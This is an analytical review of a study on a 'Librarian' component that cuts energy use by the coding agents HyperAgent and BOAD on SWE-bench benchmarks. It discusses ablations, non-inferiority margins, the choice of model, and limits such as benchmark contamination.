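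Cho and colleagues tested the Librarian's features by removing them one at a time on 100 tasks with the 27B model. When the Librarian had to write out code instead of pointing to it, HyperAgent used 62 kJ more per run. That is about twice what the Librarian saved on the full benchmark, so HyperAgent would probably use less energy with no Librarian than with one that copies out code. For BOAD, the most useful restriction was allowing the Librarian only to locate code, not analyse it. Memory of earlier searches, the central feature of the design, saved the least energy in both systems (20 kJ for HyperAgent and 3 kJ for BOAD).

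None of the eight reduced versions passed fewer tasks than the full Librarian, and six passed between one and four more. The savings may slightly reduce the number of tasks passed, but the difference could also be due to chance. Each system's four reduced versions were compared with the same full run, so one unlucky full run would make all four look better.

### The published tests

Cho and colleagues used all 500 tasks to test the savings with the Wilcoxon test and the pass rates for non-inferiority. The reductions in output tokens and energy were significant in seven of the eight comparisons after Holm's correction. The exception was the Librarian with a terse HyperAgent on the 35B model, where mean energy fell by 7% (p = 0.15).

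The advertised savings of 11% to 30% combine results from two benchmarks. With ordinary prompts, savings on SWE-bench Verified were 11% to 25%. The 30% figure comes from a smaller test on other tasks.

The Librarian's pass rate was non-inferior in all eight comparisons with a margin of 3.5 points, but in only five with a margin of 2 points. Cho and colleagues report the first result in the main text and the second in an appendix, and they don't justify either margin. If each comparison is judged separately with Holm's correction, only three pass at 2 points.

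These overall tests provide very little information about the longest tasks, because no configuration passed more than ten of the 22, and failing all ten would lower the overall pass rate by only two points.

The p-values imply that adding the Librarian changed the outcome of roughly 54 to 78 tasks in each comparison, or 11% to 16% of the benchmark. With that many changed outcomes, even the largest gain, 11 tasks for HyperAgent on the 27B model, is not statistically significant (McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.2). The study therefore supports the claim that the Librarian preserves the overall pass rate to within 3.5 points, but not that it improves the rate.

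#### Margins that add up

Terse prompting alone saved more energy than the Librarian in three of the four settings, and it requires only a paragraph of instructions. Over the four settings, it lost a net 27 passes on easier tasks and gained four on harder ones, a different pattern from dropping old outputs. Saving energy can therefore reduce success on easier tasks rather than harder ones, though a loss of this size could also be chance.

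Combining terse prompting with the Librarian used the least energy in every setting, and cut energy by 46% for HyperAgent on the 27B model. But the published test compares the combination with terse prompting alone, where the number of tasks passed differs by two. The combination passes 11 fewer tasks than the original system. It could be non-inferior to the original with a margin of 3.5 points only if the two disagreed on fewer than 16 tasks, and every published comparison has at least three times that many disagreements. Losses that are each within the margin can add up, so a developer who makes several changes in a row should test the final agent against the original.

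### The choice of model

The choice of model affected energy use more than any of the three changes did. With the Librarian, BOAD passed 359 tasks on the 27B model and 358 on the 35B model, but used 80% less energy on the 35B model. The overall figures therefore strongly favor the 35B model.

The two models nearly tied because the 27B model passed eight more of the harder tasks but seven fewer of the easier ones. A gap of eight tasks in a single comparison could be due to chance, but the 27B model passed more of the harder tasks in all ten configurations, by between 3 and 23 tasks. It passed fewer of the easier tasks in three of the ten.

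Each of the eight extra successes on harder tasks used an additional 1,671 kJ, or about 7 cents of electricity at the same price as before. A user who can recognise long tasks in advance could send those to the 27B model and the rest to the 35B model. Otherwise, they would have to weigh a fivefold increase in energy on every task against better results on less than a third of them.

### A second benchmark

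Cho and colleagues also ran the 27B model on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench-Live, a collection of more recent issues. The tasks come from 46 repositories, 41 of which are not in SWE-bench Verified.

| | Passes | Energy per run |
|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent | 23 | 182 kJ |
| HyperAgent with Librarian | 21 | 128 kJ |
| BOAD | 23 | 117 kJ |
| BOAD with Librarian | 25 | 83 kJ |

The saving was about 30% for HyperAgent and 29% for BOAD, so it doesn't depend on the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The evidence on success is much weaker. HyperAgent's pass count fell by two, and even if the versions' results differed on only those two tasks, the lower bound would be −4.3 points, which would fail the 3.5-point test that the Librarian passed on the larger benchmark.

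Samples of 100 tasks are also unreliable for measuring absolute energy use. In two other experiments with the same model, each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the unmodified HyperAgent used 115 kJ per run in one and 147 kJ in the other. That difference is as large as the Librarian's saving, so comparing two systems' averages on different samples would be almost worthless. Cho and colleagues avoid this by running both systems on the same tasks.

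### How far the results carry

Each task's bin is based on a single reference run, so chance can easily put a task in the wrong bin. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same agent often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens and then follow different strategies. Such errors matter most for the bin with the 22 longest tasks, because moving three or four of them would change it considerably.

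Each configuration also ran only once per task, so differences of a point or two are within the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between identical runs of older models.

The energy figures cover only the GPU, and the set-up favoured the Librarian. Cho and colleagues gave the server enough memory to keep every conversation cached for the whole run. The Librarian rereads its search history at each request, which takes little computation when that history is cached. On a busy server that has to discard cached data, rereading would take more computation and the saving could shrink. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that results for models with 3 to 27 billion active parameters may not hold for open models with more than 500 billion.

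This study's use of SWE-bench Verified is a limitation. OpenAI has abandoned the benchmark, though Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 still gave a score on it in June 2026. R&D World (2026) lists that score as 95.0%, compared with 57% to 72% for the systems in this study. A technique that saves energy for an agent that fails three tasks in ten may save less for one that rarely fails.

Estimates of the share of faulty tasks also differ. Epoch AI put it at 5–10%, while OpenAI's audit implies at least 16%, or about 82 tasks. If OpenAI is right, a model that passes 95% of the benchmark must pass at least 57 tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A model could do that if it saw the fixes in training.

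Faulty tasks and memorised fixes affect systems with the same model about equally, so they don't invalidate the comparison between HyperAgent with and without the Librarian. They could still change the size of the saving. A model that has memorised a fix needs to search less for the code, so the Librarian would save less. The larger savings on SWE-Bench-Live fit this explanation, but the tasks there are also harder for these systems, which could also increase the savings.
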